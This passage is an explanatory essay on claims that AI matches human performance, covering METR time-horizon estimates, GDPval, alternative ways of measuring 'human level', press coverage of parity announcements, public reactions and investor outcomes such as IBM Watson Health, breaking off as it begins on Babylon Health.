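GPT-4's time horizon was 4 minutes, according to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026). Kwa and colleagues estimated that OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of around 110 minutes, and found that the longest horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, or a little more than threefold a year. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported a doubling time of about 3.6 months, or tenfold a year, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. By then, recent models such as GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks with checkable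 answers that take a person about a working week, according to Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026).

The human times behind such figures rest on few measurements. For the version of the test released in January 2026, METR (2026) measured how long people took on only five of the 31 longest tasks and estimated the rest. Human times in the November version are also mostly estimates, as Faisal notes. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data and found that the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation, but that a plausible systematic error in the human times could make the horizons themselves 2.3 times longer or shorter. The speed of improvement is therefore much better established than the length of the horizons, which is what claims that AI can do a day's or a week's work depend on.

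Horizons also apply only to the kind of work tested, mostly software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR (2026) notes that horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require looking at a screen and using a mouse, partly because models' visual abilities were poor.

### Work that is hard to score

METR's November update added tasks that no program can check. In one, models designed new tests of AI for METR's researchers to use, and the researchers judged none of the designs useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments less well than people did. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives a likely reason. Reinforcement learning, the training method behind much of the progress in coding and mathematics, rewards a model for successful attempts, so it works best where a computer can quickly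 tell which attempts succeeded. The update included few tasks that no program can check, so the results show a weakness but not how large it is.

Two other results from the same month support the same conclusion. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met Epoch's standard for its employees. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, used data that OpenAI and Google had published about the tasks their staff give to AI. Naam estimated the horizon for 80% success at about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google. Horizons extrapolated from METR's chart for the same models were 33 and 41 times longer. Some of that gap may come from the choice of tasks, because employees can give AI vague or impossible work, and nobody measured how often a colleague would have succeeded at it.

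### From tasks to a job

Many readers take results like GDPval's as evidence about whole jobs. They reason that an occupation consists of tasks, that the test samples those tasks, and that because AI's work on the sample is as good as a professional's, AI can do the whole job as well. OpenAI did not draw this conclusion. Its 2025 announcement describes most jobs as "more than just a collection of tasks" that somebody could write down. But Transformer's *Against the METR graph* observes that people who share METR's chart often imply or say outright that AI may soon replace a large share of office workers.

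The inference assumes that tasks arrive fully specified. GDPval's requests include instructions on where to find the data, how to approach the problem and how to format the result. When Patwardhan and colleagues cut the requests to 42% of their length by leaving out such details, GPT-5 did worse, mostly because it failed to work out the context. In a real job, finding out what to do can be the hard part. OpenAI gives the example of a lawyer who has to talk to a client before deciding that a legal brief is the right approach. METR similarly notes that the contractors in its human baseline had little background on each task, so a two-hour task is one that a new hire could do in two hours. Somebody who knows the project would be faster, and the model should be compared with that person to judge whether it can take over the job.

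The inference also depends on mistakes being equally harmful whoever makes them. A win-or-tie rate counts every loss equally. Patwardhan and colleagues had other professionals grade GPT-5's losses by severity. About half were acceptable but weaker than the human version, and 29% were bad or worse, including roughly 3% that were catastrophic, such as a wrong diagnosis or a recommendation to commit fraud. In the remaining 23%, the new graders thought the model's work was better.

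If GPT-5 lost about 60% of its comparisons, roughly one deliverable in 55 was catastrophic. The professional's version costs $361 on average, so using the model's work unchecked would save money only if the average catastrophe cost less than about $20,000. Professionals make catastrophic mistakes too, but the study did not measure how often. Without that rate, nobody can say whether the model's mistakes would cost an employer more, so the assumption is untested.

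Finally, the inference assumes that a job divides into separate tasks. GDPval left out physical work and any task that depends on talking to other people, unwritten knowledge or an employer's own software. An occupation could qualify even if up to 40% of its weighted tasks were not digital. For nurses, the test covers documents such as care plans but not patient care. A famous forecast about radiologists has already proved wrong because it treated one task as the whole job. However, employers can reorganise work so that one person specifies and checks tasks that several people used to do. That could eliminate many jobs even if AI never does any whole job as well as a person.

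### The case that the gaps will close soon

Those who expect AI to do whole jobs soon mostly accept these limitations but think they are temporary, and the record supports them. GPT-4o succeeded on one GDPval comparison in eight, and within two years the best model succeeded on about three in four. Patwardhan and colleagues raised GPT-5's rate by five points, partly by telling it to check its own formatting. By November 2026, METR judged Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, whereas every model a year earlier had been "clearly below the bar". METR still found none of the designs good enough to use.

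*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) argues from software tasks. In January 2026 the longest horizon was about five hours, and Cotra, who now works at METR, guessed that it would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. Some weeks later Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, and Cotra called the forecast much too conservative. The 12-hour estimate was very uncertain (the range was 5 to 66 hours), but the model had solved 14 of the 19 longest tasks at least once.

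The more ambitious version of the argument is that AI will help close its own gaps. In November, a METR investigation found that AI might be doubling the pace of AI progress at Anthropic. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that if this acceleration compounds, a simple extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. Poor judgment in models would then matter only briefly, because better models would soon replace them.

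Much depends on whether progress on work that can be checked automatically carries over to work that can't. AI research includes plenty of both, since writing and testing code is checkable but choosing which question to study is not. Naam calculated that the horizon on tasks from OpenAI's own staff grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations from METR's chart predicted. But models are also improving on work that can't be checked automatically, as shown by their progress on test design, where they went from clearly failing to borderline in only a year.

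## Whether "human level" can be measured: the positions

Most critics of the claims about speech, translation and reading accepted that people and machines could be compared fairly, but objected to how particular comparisons were made. Other researchers dispute the idea of "human level" itself. Their positions overlap, and some researchers have contributed to more than one. José Hernández-Orallo, of the Polytechnic University of Valencia, co-wrote both a proposal for measuring AI against all of humanity and an article in Science that questions whether AI should aim to match humans at all.

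### Better baselines

The most optimistic view is that researchers can compare people and machines soundly but have mostly done it carelessly. Romero and colleagues cite a 2025 review of human baselines, by Kevin Wei and others, which found that studies often used small samples or whoever was easy to recruit, gave people and models different sets of questions, and reported scores without any measure of uncertainty. The best argument for this view is that all of these faults can be fixed by ordinary means.

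The *STREAM (ChemBio)* checklist sets out such remedies as reporting requirements. Besides the details mentioned in the opening section, developers have to state what resources the people tested could use. They must justify summarising the human scores by anything other than the average or the measure they use for the model. Under such a rule, IBM would have had to justify taking the best of three transcribers as its human standard. A developer with no human baseline has to explain why one would be inappropriate or impractical, and offer another reference point, such as experts' judgement. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three developers' reports from that spring with the checklist. The reports included many of the details inconsistently, and a few appeared in none of them.

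Even a flawless human baseline measures only the people who took the test. IBM and Microsoft both documented their transcribers with some care, but this did not settle which transcribers a machine should have to match. Good baselines are also becoming more expensive as tasks get longer.

### A scale for the whole population

Romero and colleagues want to replace "the human average" with a scale on which each level corresponds to a share of the world's population. The level of a question is

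L = −log_B(p)

where p is the share of people in the world who would answer it correctly and B is a base that sets how much rarer success becomes with each level. With a base of 10, one person in ten can answer a question at level 1, one in a hundred at level 2 and one in a thousand at level 3.

Nobody has tested a random sample of humanity, so the researchers estimate p. They start from published tests that give people's success rates on individual questions, including international school assessments and a two-minute reasoning test from UK Biobank, a large British health study. A language model rates how much each question demands of 18 abilities and kinds of knowledge. A language model also estimates how the whole world would do on the question, given its text, a description of the people who took the test and their success rate. The researchers instruct it to allow for age, access to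 schooling and what people forget after leaving school.

The researchers then calculate a separate base for each ability. For knowledge the base is about 5, so roughly one person in 130 can answer a question at level 3. For volume, which is roughly how much material a task involves, the base is about 32, so only about one person in 33,000 could complete a task at level 3. A system that reached level 3 on both would match a well-informed person in knowledge but exceed almost everyone in volume, and an average over a benchmark would hide that difference.

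The method's main advantage is that human results would stay useful beyond the benchmark they came from. Researchers could place a new and harder test on the same scale without recruiting people to take it. Early results suggest that, relative to people, current AI is further ahead in knowledge than in other abilities.

The weak point is the estimate of p. To check it, Romero and colleagues gave language models the success rates of one subgroup, such as younger people, and had them predict the rates of everyone who took the test. On a set of reasoning questions, the predictions were off by 3 to 4 percentage points on average, while the subgroup's own rates were off by about 7. On an international school test of mathematics and science, the predictions were off by 12 to 16 points. Their correlation with the true rates there was about 0.5 to 0.7, compared with about 0.83 for the subgroups'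 unadjusted rates, so the adjustment seems to have made the estimates worse. The check is also easier than the real task, because each subgroup was part of the group whose results the model had to predict. Romero and colleagues acknowledge that language models have Western biases and that the errors grow with cultural distance.

Even a perfect estimate would leave open the choice of comparison group. Hardly anyone can read a chest X-ray, so a mediocre program would score far above most people and still be worse than every radiologist. Comparing a program with the whole population is informative about general abilities such as reasoning, but a hospital needs to know how the program compares with the people it would otherwise employ.

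### Failing the way people fail

*On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* (Ying, Collins and colleagues, 2025) separates "human-level" from "human-like" because two systems with the same score can otherwise have little in common. A human-level system gets as many answers right as people do. A human-like one also hesitates over the same questions as people, makes similar mistakes and gives a similar spread of answers.

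The difference matters because, as with exams, people use a score to guess what else the test taker can do. *Visual Categorization* gives the example of a cat drawn with elephant skin, which a neural network may classify as an elephant although a person still sees a cat. The network and the person might score equally well on ordinary photographs. The University of Auckland's *Blindspots in AI vision revealed in study* (2026) describes models that interpret images but have trouble with simple tasks such as separating two overlapping shapes. Storrs, one of the researchers, calls this "an incredibly rare pattern of deficits" among people.

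Ying and colleagues also tested whether benchmark answers match what people think. They took 30 questions from each of nine benchmarks on subjects such as irony, morality and social situations, and collected about ten answers to each question from 117 online participants. The participants agreed with the official answer 69.7% of the time on average. On one benchmark, which asks whether a remark is supportive, they agreed 45% of the time, less than the 50% expected from guessing. Participants rated one remark, "There's nothing wrong with the quotations or discussing her art", 69 out of 100 for supportiveness, although its official label is "unsupportive". A model can beat people on such a test by learning the preferences of whoever wrote the labels, as on SuperGLUE. The samples were small and some participants may have been careless, but carelessness would not explain a result below chance.

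They mainly recommend using people's actual answers as the standard, including how those answers vary and how confident people are. They also want tests to be based on a theory of the ability being tested. Many tests of whether AI can reason about other people's beliefs adapt a single task from child psychology, though one review found 220 tasks and measures in that field.

Ying and colleagues themselves acknowledge that copying human mistakes may do harm where an answer is objectively right, as with a mathematical proof. Researchers can also test directly whether a skill carries over, as they did when they tried SQuAD programs on product reviews. Likeness to humans is most important where there is no right answer, or where somebody has to predict what the system will do next.

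Imitation tests are one way to measure likeness to humans. In *Can Machines Imitate Humans?*, Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues collected answers from 636 people and 37 AI systems on six tasks, such as captioning a picture, naming an associated word and holding a conversation. They ran 72,191 trials with 1,916 human judges, who usually saw one answer and said whether a person or a machine had produced it. Nature Human Behaviour published the study in October 2026 as *Turing-like tests for language and vision demonstrate a narrowing gap*.

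Judges recognised 67% of the human captions as human and 46% of the AI captions as AI, an average of 57%, which is not far above the 50% expected from guessing. The average was also 57% for conversations, and it was 53% for word associations. Imitating people well had little to do with performing well on standard measures. Of two captioning systems, GIT scored higher for caption quality, but judges more often took BLIP's captions for human ones. This supports the distinction that Ying and colleagues draw, since a ranking by quality would not have shown that BLIP imitated people better.

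The study also shows that "indistinguishable" depends on the judge. A simple program trained on thousands of captions recognised 72% of the human ones and 83% of the AI ones without seeing the pictures, though a version trained on only 40 captions did worse than human judges. The format of the test mattered too. When judges could question a person and a machine directly, they always identified OpenAI's GPT-3.5, but not always a Meta model with its safeguards turned off. In Jones and Bergen's live test, judges took another Meta model, Llama 3.1, for the human 56% of the time when it played a persona, according to UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*.

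### People working with AI

The most radical critics think matching people is the wrong goal. Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that benchmarks influence what developers build, and that testing AI alone against a person alone rewards systems that replace the person. Such a test gives no credit for asking a useful question, admitting uncertainty or helping somebody learn. They cite an experiment in which the most accurate system was not the best partner, because people found it hard to predict when it would be wrong.

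They would measure how much better people do with the system than without it. In their suggested first study, software developers would fix real problems in open-source projects. Some would work alone and some with an AI, either together in real time or by handing work back and forth. In another condition, the AI would work alone. The researchers would record how many problems each arrangement solved, how long it took and how often people were right to accept or override the AI's suggestions. They would also test the developers' unaided skill before and after to see whether using the AI had made them better or worse at their own work, which a parity test cannot detect.

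*Beyond the Turing Test* (2026), from the Cambridge research centre CHIA, summarises three standpoints for judging AI that a related article in *Science* proposed in August 2026. Under this proposal, evaluators would consider whether a system's particular strengths and weaknesses suit its role, whether working with it leaves people more capable, and whether its use benefits society as a whole.

Studies with people are slow and expensive, and their results vary with the participants' skill. Kulveit and colleagues would reserve them for systems close to release and use cheap tests of the AI alone for early screening. For the stages in between, they suggest using language models to simulate users, but concede that simulated users probably underrepresent people's biases, fatigue and diversity.

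Calculating what a team adds requires knowing how the person and the AI each do alone, so the old comparison supplies two of the four conditions in the proposed study. Where AI alone does better than a doctor with AI, as Emanuel and his co-authors argue for some medical decisions, a developer that reported only the team's result would hide the most important finding. Kulveit and colleagues accept that solo tests answer a real question but object to treating it as the only one. That position is more defensible than you would expect from their title. They offer less support for the idea that different benchmarks would change how employers use AI, and employers can save on wages whatever researchers measure.

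### The case for parity claims

None of these proposals produces a result as easy to understand as "as good as a person". Most people don't know what an F1 score of 88 means, but they know roughly what a typist, a translator or a doctor can do. Even Romero and colleagues call comparison with humans critical for working out when AI can automate a task and for informing policymakers and the public about risks. But "a doctor" is an imprecise unit, because it might mean a tired generalist or the best specialist in the country.

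Kulveit and colleagues grant that trying to beat human scores brought rapid progress. Announcements of parity also improved the measurements. Disputes over Microsoft's claims led to IBM's more careful study of transcribers and to the recommendations for judging translation.

Defenders can add that several objections soon went out of date. Programs had overtaken people on both versions of SQuAD by March 2019. Anyone the critics had convinced that machines were decades away from answering such questions was more badly misled than someone who believed the headlines. But this defends the claims as forecasts, and companies presented them as descriptions of the present. The argument also holds only for the task that the researchers tested, as Hinton's forecast about radiologists showed.

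### Microsoft's announcement, part by part

Microsoft's medical claim of October 2026 shows how much a reader can learn by separating the five components of a parity claim. The table compares the information in news reports with what a careful reader would look up in the study itself, which appeared in Science.

| Component | What the news reports supply | What to look up in the study |
|---|---|---|
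| System | MAI-DxO, which coordinates several AI agents as a panel of virtual doctors | Which language model it ran on, at what setting, and whether hospitals can buy that version |
| Test items | 304 complicated cases from The New England Journal of Medicine | Whether the doctors attempted all of them, and how many the model could have seen in training |
| Measure | Share of cases diagnosed correctly, and the estimated cost of the tests ordered | Who graded the answers, and how often the system finds disease in healthy people |
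| Human baseline | Generalist doctors: 22% correct without reference works, 36% with them | How many doctors took part, how the researchers recruited them, and whether the same ones worked under both conditions |
| Rule for comparing | 83% against 36% | The margins of error, and the scores on cases that both sides attempted |

These details mattered in the 2025 version of the test, by Nori and colleagues, where the doctors attempted only some of the cases. Microsoft AI's *The Path to Medical Superintelligence*, which announced the 2025 result, named six families of models that the company had tried, so "Microsoft's system" could mean several things. The new score of 83% is slightly below the 2025 score of 85.5%, which came from the most accurate setting, and the two scores are comparable only if the setting and the grading were the same.

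Microsoft deserves credit for testing doctors both with and without reference works, conditions in which their scores differed by 14 points. Had the company published only the lower score, it could have advertised a system nearly four times as accurate as doctors, rather than the "more than twice" that Revell reported. Carvalho, Madden and Paramsothy (2025) objected in *AI vs doctors* that bold claims rested on research that no journal had reviewed, but that complaint has also lapsed.

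Statistical significance hardly matters here, unlike in the disputes over speech and translation. Even if the doctors again attempted only 56 cases, the margin of error on their 36% would be about 13 points either way, far smaller than the 47-point gap. The choice of cases and doctors matters more. The figures support the claim that, on difficult published cases in a simulation, the system found the right diagnosis far more often than generalists with reference works. The headline of International Business Times UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing* (2026) continues "Than Real Doctors", which leaves out both the simulation and the word "generalist".

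Finding out what the system would do for patients requires a different kind of study. Microsoft is preparing one at a hospital in Boston to assess how the system performs alongside clinicians, according to International Business Times.

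## What the public concluded from parity announcements

Most people learn of parity claims from headlines, and critics such as Rico Sennrich have long feared that they draw the wrong conclusion. The critics argue that a company makes a claim about one test, the press leaves out the limits, and readers come to believe that machines can do more than they can. As a result, the critics say, readers trust AI too much or worry about it more than they should. The evidence that the press leaves out the limits is fairly good, at least for one well-known case, but the evidence about readers is much weaker.

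### From the press release to the headline

That case is the reading announcement of January 2018, when programs from Alibaba and Microsoft narrowly beat the human score on SQuAD, a test of finding answers in short Wikipedia passages. The companies' own wording was only partly narrow, so the claim was already broad before journalists reported it. Alibaba referred to the test, calling the result "the first time that a machine has outperformed humans on such a test". But its scientist Luo Si spoke in the same week of machines surpassing humans in reading comprehension, without that limit. Microsoft said that its program could answer questions about a document "as well as a human".

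Headlines broadened the parity claims by leaving out the test they were based on, as in Bloomberg's *Computer AI Can Now Read Better Than You Do* (2018) and Fox Business' *Microsoft Created AI That Reads Just as Well as Humans*. CNN's story opened with "The robots are coming, and they can read", and the local television station WTKR ran it under the headline *Computers are getting better than humans at reading* (2018).

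The articles under these headlines were more careful. CNN named the test, printed both scores and said Alibaba had won "narrowly". It also quoted a Microsoft spokesman who called such tests useful benchmarks and said AI was most valuable when it worked with people. But CNN did not mention that the answer is always in the passage, or that the human score came from online workers paid a few cents per question. Bloomberg wrote that the program had answered more than 100,000 questions, which is the size of the whole collection, not the test.

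The remarks about jobs changed most. Georgia Tech's *Robots Can Now Read Better Than Humans* (2018) is a repost that keeps the headline of a Newsweek article quoting one of the university's researchers. A week after the announcements, a columnist took up the same point in *Computers read better than humans* (2018), published in The Daily Campus, the University of Connecticut's student newspaper.

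| Who | What they said about jobs |
|---|---|
| Luo Si's statement | The technology "can be gradually applied" to tasks such as customer service, "decreasing the need for human input in an unprecedented way" |
| CNN | Luo acknowledged that a significant number of workers would probably lose their jobs |
| Newsweek | "Millions of jobs at risk" |
| The Daily Campus | Luo claimed that workers are losing their jobs |

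Corrections began at once. On 15 January the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus warned on Twitter of "grossly misleading reports" and wrote that the programs could highlight relevant passages but did not understand them. A Washington Post story, reprinted in the New England newspaper Valley News, quoted several researchers. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, called the result a large step for the companies' marketing "but a small step for humankind". Stephen Merity of the software company Salesforce thought it an "amazing achievement" but said calling it superhuman was "madness". *AI can read! Tech firms race to smarten up thinking machines* (O'Brien, 2018), published by the Associated Press on 23 January, quoted in its subheading the view that computers were "a long way" from reading as people do. On 30 January, two weeks after CNN's story, Full Fact answered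 "They're not" to the question of whether computers were getting better than humans at reading.

The corrections had faults too. The Next Web, which had told readers in 2016 that robots now transcribed speech as well as humans, objected that a lead of a fraction of a point was "hardly indicative of millions of jobs suddenly being at stake". But its article began by saying that the two programs were the first to beat humans at reading comprehension, and it wrongly said that they could search all of Wikipedia. Full Fact attributed the sentence about "the first time" to CNN, but CNN was quoting Alibaba.

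These articles are not a random sample, and several are memorable because they were bad. They show that prominent outlets left out the limits of one claim, but not how often outlets do this. Such exaggeration is old. *A Basic Lack of Understanding* (Cook, 2018) cites a Telegraph headline from January 1950, "ACE may be fastest brain", about a prototype computer.

Most systematic studies of coverage have not measured whether it inflated research claims. *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2016) analysed 30 years of articles in The New York Times. Paragraphs about AI were labelled with the hopes and fears they expressed, and the study calculated the share of each year's AI articles that contained each one. The share expressing a fear of losing control of AI rose to more than three times its 1980s level. This is good evidence that the subject matter of the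 coverage changed. But the study did not check the articles against the research they described, so it can't show whether inflated claims were responsible.

### What readers came to believe

The student columnist believed the headline, but that is only one person's reaction. A change of belief is better documented after a different kind of event. In March 2016, Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo won four of five games of Go in Seoul against Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players.

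The South China Morning Post's *Now it's personal* recalls a South Korean headline about the "Horrifying Evolution" of AI, and a Go correspondent's account of a gloomy night after which "many people drank alcohol". Maeng (2018), in *"Alphago Shock" and AI's Effect on Korean Society*, writes that AlphaGo's win set off unprecedented interest in AI in South Korea. *Us vs. Them* (2017) reports interviews with 22 people about the match, who spoke of AlphaGo as an "other", comparable to a human being, and dreaded that it might one day threaten humanity's existence.

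Interviews like these can show what form people's fear took, but not how common it was or how much of it the match caused, because there was no comparison with people who had not followed the games. The fear may not have lasted. In a 2024 survey of 765 people by South Korea's science ministry, about six in ten thought AI brought more benefits than risks, according to Daum News' *Six out of 10 Koreans believe AI brings more benefits than risks*. The survey was conducted online, eight years after the match, so it is weak evidence of how people felt in 2016.

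AlphaGo also fits the critics' argument badly, because the claim made about it was sound. The human baseline was a champion who was trying to win, and millions of people could watch. Experts changed their minds as well. Conn (2016) reports in *AlphaGo and AI Fears* that most AI researchers had thought such a win was probably a decade away, and quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell: "It tells you that the techniques may be more powerful than we thought." Members of the public who concluded that AI was advancing faster than expected were right.

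Showing that reading about AI changes people's views requires assigning the reading at random, as Santoro and Monin did in *The AI Effect* (2023). In one of their experiments, according to Stanford's business school, about 800 people read either an article called "The Artificial Intelligence Revolution" or one about the remarkable attributes of trees, then rated how essential each of 20 traits is to being human. Those who had read about AI gave higher ratings to traits that people think machines lack, such as personality, morality and relationships.

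Because participants were randomly assigned, it is reasonable to conclude that the article caused the difference. But the difference was in how they viewed people, and the experiment did not measure what they thought machines could do. Because the comparison was with trees, any news of AI progress, accurate or inflated, might have had the same effect. A direct test of the critics' argument would have one group read a headline such as Bloomberg's and another group read the same story with the result's limits included.

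### Three accounts of the effect

Critics who agree that inflated claims do harm disagree about the kind of harm. Some expect people who read that AI has matched humans to rely on systems that don't deserve it. Others expect them to fear for their jobs or for their control over machines. A third possibility is that people learn to ignore such claims, and go on ignoring them when they become true.

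| | Overtrust | Fear of replacement | Discounting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following the AI's bad advice | More often | No more often, perhaps less | No change |
| Worry about jobs and control | No change, or less | More | No change |
| Response to a later, true claim | Trust rises again | Worry rises again | Weaker than the evidence warrants |

Different accounts of what the public concluded can be true of different people, or even of the same person. A translator, for example, may use a chatbot for medical advice and still expect it to ruin the translation business.

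### Overtrust

Overtrust has the best experimental support. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023) surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries and gave them an identification task in a national-security setting. Participants could change their answers after seeing advice from a human or an AI, and the descriptions of the adviser varied. Those with above-average trust in AI were substantially more likely to switch when they read that the algorithm had completed "extensive testing and training". That description mattered less to participants with less trust in AI. About 46% of respondents agreed that AI was, on balance, more accurate than humans.

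A statement that a system has passed extensive testing works much like a parity claim, since both reassure readers about the system without explaining what it gets wrong. However, the participants did not read that the AI had beaten anybody. The researchers also could not assign people to be trusting, so the difference between the two groups may come from something else that trusting people have in common.

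*The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2024) shows that relying on AI advice can make people's judgments worse. Participants read transcripts of a game show in which some contestants were lying, and used an AI's advice to try to identify the one telling the truth. Only some participants learned the AI's accuracy rate before their final guess. When the AI was inaccurate and participants didn't know its accuracy rate, they did worse than they had unaided. Their performance recovered when they knew the rate. An accurate AI helped whether or not participants knew its accuracy rate.

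The remedy in that experiment was an accuracy rate for the task at hand. A parity announcement also comes with a figure, but it measures accuracy on the company's test items, not on the user's problem. Someone who learned in 2018 that a program scored 82% on Wikipedia passages, and then used it on product reviews, would have had a precise but misleading estimate of its accuracy.

### Fear of replacement

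Evidence of public fear comes mostly from surveys, and much of it only coincides in time with parity claims. Conn's article appeared a week after a British Science Association survey in which 60% of the public feared that AI would take over jobs and 36% that it would destroy humanity. The survey came out in the same week as AlphaGo's win, but its answers were probably collected earlier, and its respondents were in Britain, where few people play Go.

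People do express the worry in terms of replacement when they can use their own words. In *Exciting, Useful, Worrying, Futuristic* (2020), a survey of about 10,000 people in eight countries, the researchers classed 2,129 people's answers as worried. Only 13% of those people thought AI would be mostly good for society. One Canadian respondent found AI interesting and useful but worried about lost jobs and about machines "getting smart enough to take over". That idea could have come from a parity headline or from a film.

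*Conservatism predicts aversion to consequential Artificial Intelligence* reports an experiment in which 400 online workers read that AI had beaten chess grandmasters and quiz champions and could already do many jobs better than people. Conservatives disliked AI more than other readers did, but because everyone read the same text, the experiment cannot show whether the text made anyone dislike AI.

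*Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) reviews earlier polls and finds that concern consistently outweighs excitement, and that concern about risks appears to have risen in the few surveys that repeated their questions. ChatGPT was released during this period, in late 2022, and trying the technology for themselves may have worried people more than any announcement did.

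The largest recent figure, from October 2026, comes from a poll of 2,140 American adults reported in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026). In it, 64% said AI was developing too fast and 8% too slowly, with a margin of error of about three points. About eight in ten wanted the government to give high priority to keeping AI under human control, and a similar share to protecting workers. Fear of replacement could explain these answers, but so could several other things happening at the time. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) mentions that leaders of the AI companies were calling for a slowdown and that data centres had become an issue in the midterm elections. The share who said "too fast" was 76% among Democrats and 54% among Republicans. Supporters of both parties see the same product announcements, so at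 least some of that difference must have another cause.

A simpler explanation is that some of the worry was warranted. By the autumn of 2026 many of the claims were true, so somebody who thought AI was moving too fast might have been well informed. The critics' argument is about unwarranted worry, but a poll that measures only how people feel cannot show whether their worry is warranted.

Feeling threatened by intelligent machines may affect people's own thinking. Cha, Baek and colleagues (2019) tested this in a laboratory experiment in Seoul, reported in *Combating Identity Threat of Machine*. Participants who had first affirmed other human qualities did better on intellectual tasks than those who had not, but only when the threat was high. Perhaps Santoro and Monin's readers were protecting themselves in a similar way when they put more weight on morality and relationships.

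### Discounting

Ignoring a company that has exaggerated before is reasonable, up to a point. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20% chance that AI can do a certain job as well as people, and then a company announces that it can. If companies make such announcements whenever they are true, and also in half the cases where they are false, the reader should raise the estimate to

0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5) ≈ 33%

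If parity were announced in only 5% of the cases where it had not been reached, an announcement should raise a reader's estimate that the claim is true to 83%. Inflated claims therefore make true ones less informative, even to a reader who weighs the evidence perfectly.

Corrections can also mislead people once they are out of date. Full Fact's "They're not" was right in January 2018, but within 14 months programs had outscored people on the harder SQuAD 2.0, and fact-checkers have little reason to return to a story that people have stopped sharing. The failed forecast about radiologists could also mislead people if they took it as proof that AI reads scans badly.

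There is little direct evidence that earlier exaggerations have led people to discount claims about AI. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, less trusting participants cared less about whether the AI had been through extensive testing, as this account predicts, but nobody knows whether earlier exaggerations had made them distrustful. Rising worry suggests that the public hasn't stopped listening altogether, though people may still doubt what companies promise about usefulness while believing what they admit about danger.

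A single experiment could compare the overtrust, fear and discounting accounts. Researchers would randomly assign people to read an inflated headline, the same story with its limits, or an inflated headline followed by a correction. Everyone would then rate their worry, do a task with an AI that is sometimes wrong, and say whether they believe a new claim that is true. Overtrust would lead more people to follow the AI's wrong advice after reading only the inflated headline, and fear would lead them to report more worry. If discounting is the main effect, people who had seen the correction would be the least likely to believe the true claim.

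## What parity claims did in contracts, markets and consumer law

Investors have to put a price on announcements of human parity. Companies tell them that if a system equals people at a task, it can replace those people, and its owner will earn what they earned.

OpenAI raised money in March 2026 at a valuation of $852 billion, and Anthropic followed in May at $965 billion. Peterson (2026), in *Is the business of frontier AI companies selling tokens?*, calculated how much the two would have to sell to justify those valuations. The calculation assumes ten years of steady growth, with the companies keeping a rising share of revenue as cash after all their costs. It discounts future cash by the return investors want, adds an estimate for the years after the tenth, and finds the revenue at which the total equals the valuation. If investors want 15% a year and the companies end up keeping a quarter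 of their revenue, combined sales in the tenth year must reach $2.79 trillion. If investors accept 10% and the companies keep 40%, $733 billion is enough. In the spring of 2026 the two were selling at a rate of about $71 billion a year.

The higher figure is close to the $3 trillion that Americans earn each year in the 44 occupations of OpenAI's GDPval test. The two aren't directly comparable, since the sales would be worldwide and in mid-2030s dollars, but few other markets are that large, which helps explain why investors care whether AI can do professional work. Peterson thinks sales of subscriptions and model access could justify the prices, though only under demanding conditions. The prices have risen since. Anthropic went public in November and was valued at about $1.75 trillion on its first day of trading.

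### IBM's Watson

In 2011 IBM's program Watson beat Ken Jennings, a champion of the American television quiz *Jeopardy!*. The claim that Watson could outplay people was as sound as the one about AlphaGo, because Watson's opponents were also among the best players in the world.

IBM then moved into medicine, founding Watson Health in 2015. According to Cordon and Kaboli (2022), one aim was to improve how doctors choose treatments for cancer and diabetes. IBM bought two companies that held health data, Phytel and Explorys, then paid $1 billion for Merge Healthcare, which made medical-imaging software. The following year it paid $2.6 billion for another data company, Truven Health Analytics. In January 2022 it agreed to sell most of the unit to the investment firm Francisco Partners. Neither side disclosed the price, but PE Insights cites earlier reports of about $1 billion.

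A *Jeopardy!* clue contains everything a player needs, and the answer is a short fact that somebody has already written down. A cancer doctor has to work from records that may be incomplete, and often nobody can find out afterwards whether another treatment would have worked better. Cordon and Kaboli attribute Watson's setbacks in healthcare to variation between cases. This Week Health's *Watson for Sale, What We've Learned from Our Time Together* attributes them to a shortage of data, and says that IBM entered healthcare "loud and proud". Bad.Technology's *IBM Watson Health Sold for Parts* reports that several hospitals abandoned Watson for Oncology, the cancer product, after it gave advice that physicians called "unsafe and incorrect". That site collects stories of technological failure, so its report is weak evidence on its own, but the other two accounts also describe serious setbacks.

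The quiz win explains why people believed IBM about medicine, but it explains less of the financial loss. Much of what IBM sold was imaging software, research databases and reference tools for clinicians, as listed in AuntMinnie's *IBM to sell Watson Health assets to private equity firm*, and much of that came from companies IBM had bought. These products did not depend on whether Watson could advise a cancer doctor, so IBM may simply have paid too much for them. IBM said it was selling to concentrate on cloud computing and AI.

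Later results on written medical cases have shown that it was reasonable to expect AI to become good at diagnosis. But the systems that achieved those results used a different technology and mostly came from other companies, so an investor who bought IBM shares because of the quiz could have been right about medical AI and still lost money.

### Babylon Health

Babylon Health, a British company that offered medical consultations by smartphone, made a claim much closer to the job it wanted its software to do. In June 2018 it announced that its system had scored 81% on questions from the final exam for trainee family doctors, where the average pass mark over the previous five years was 72%. The company called this "on-par with human doctors", according to Digital Health's *Babylon Health says AI abilities ‘on par with human doctors’* (2018).

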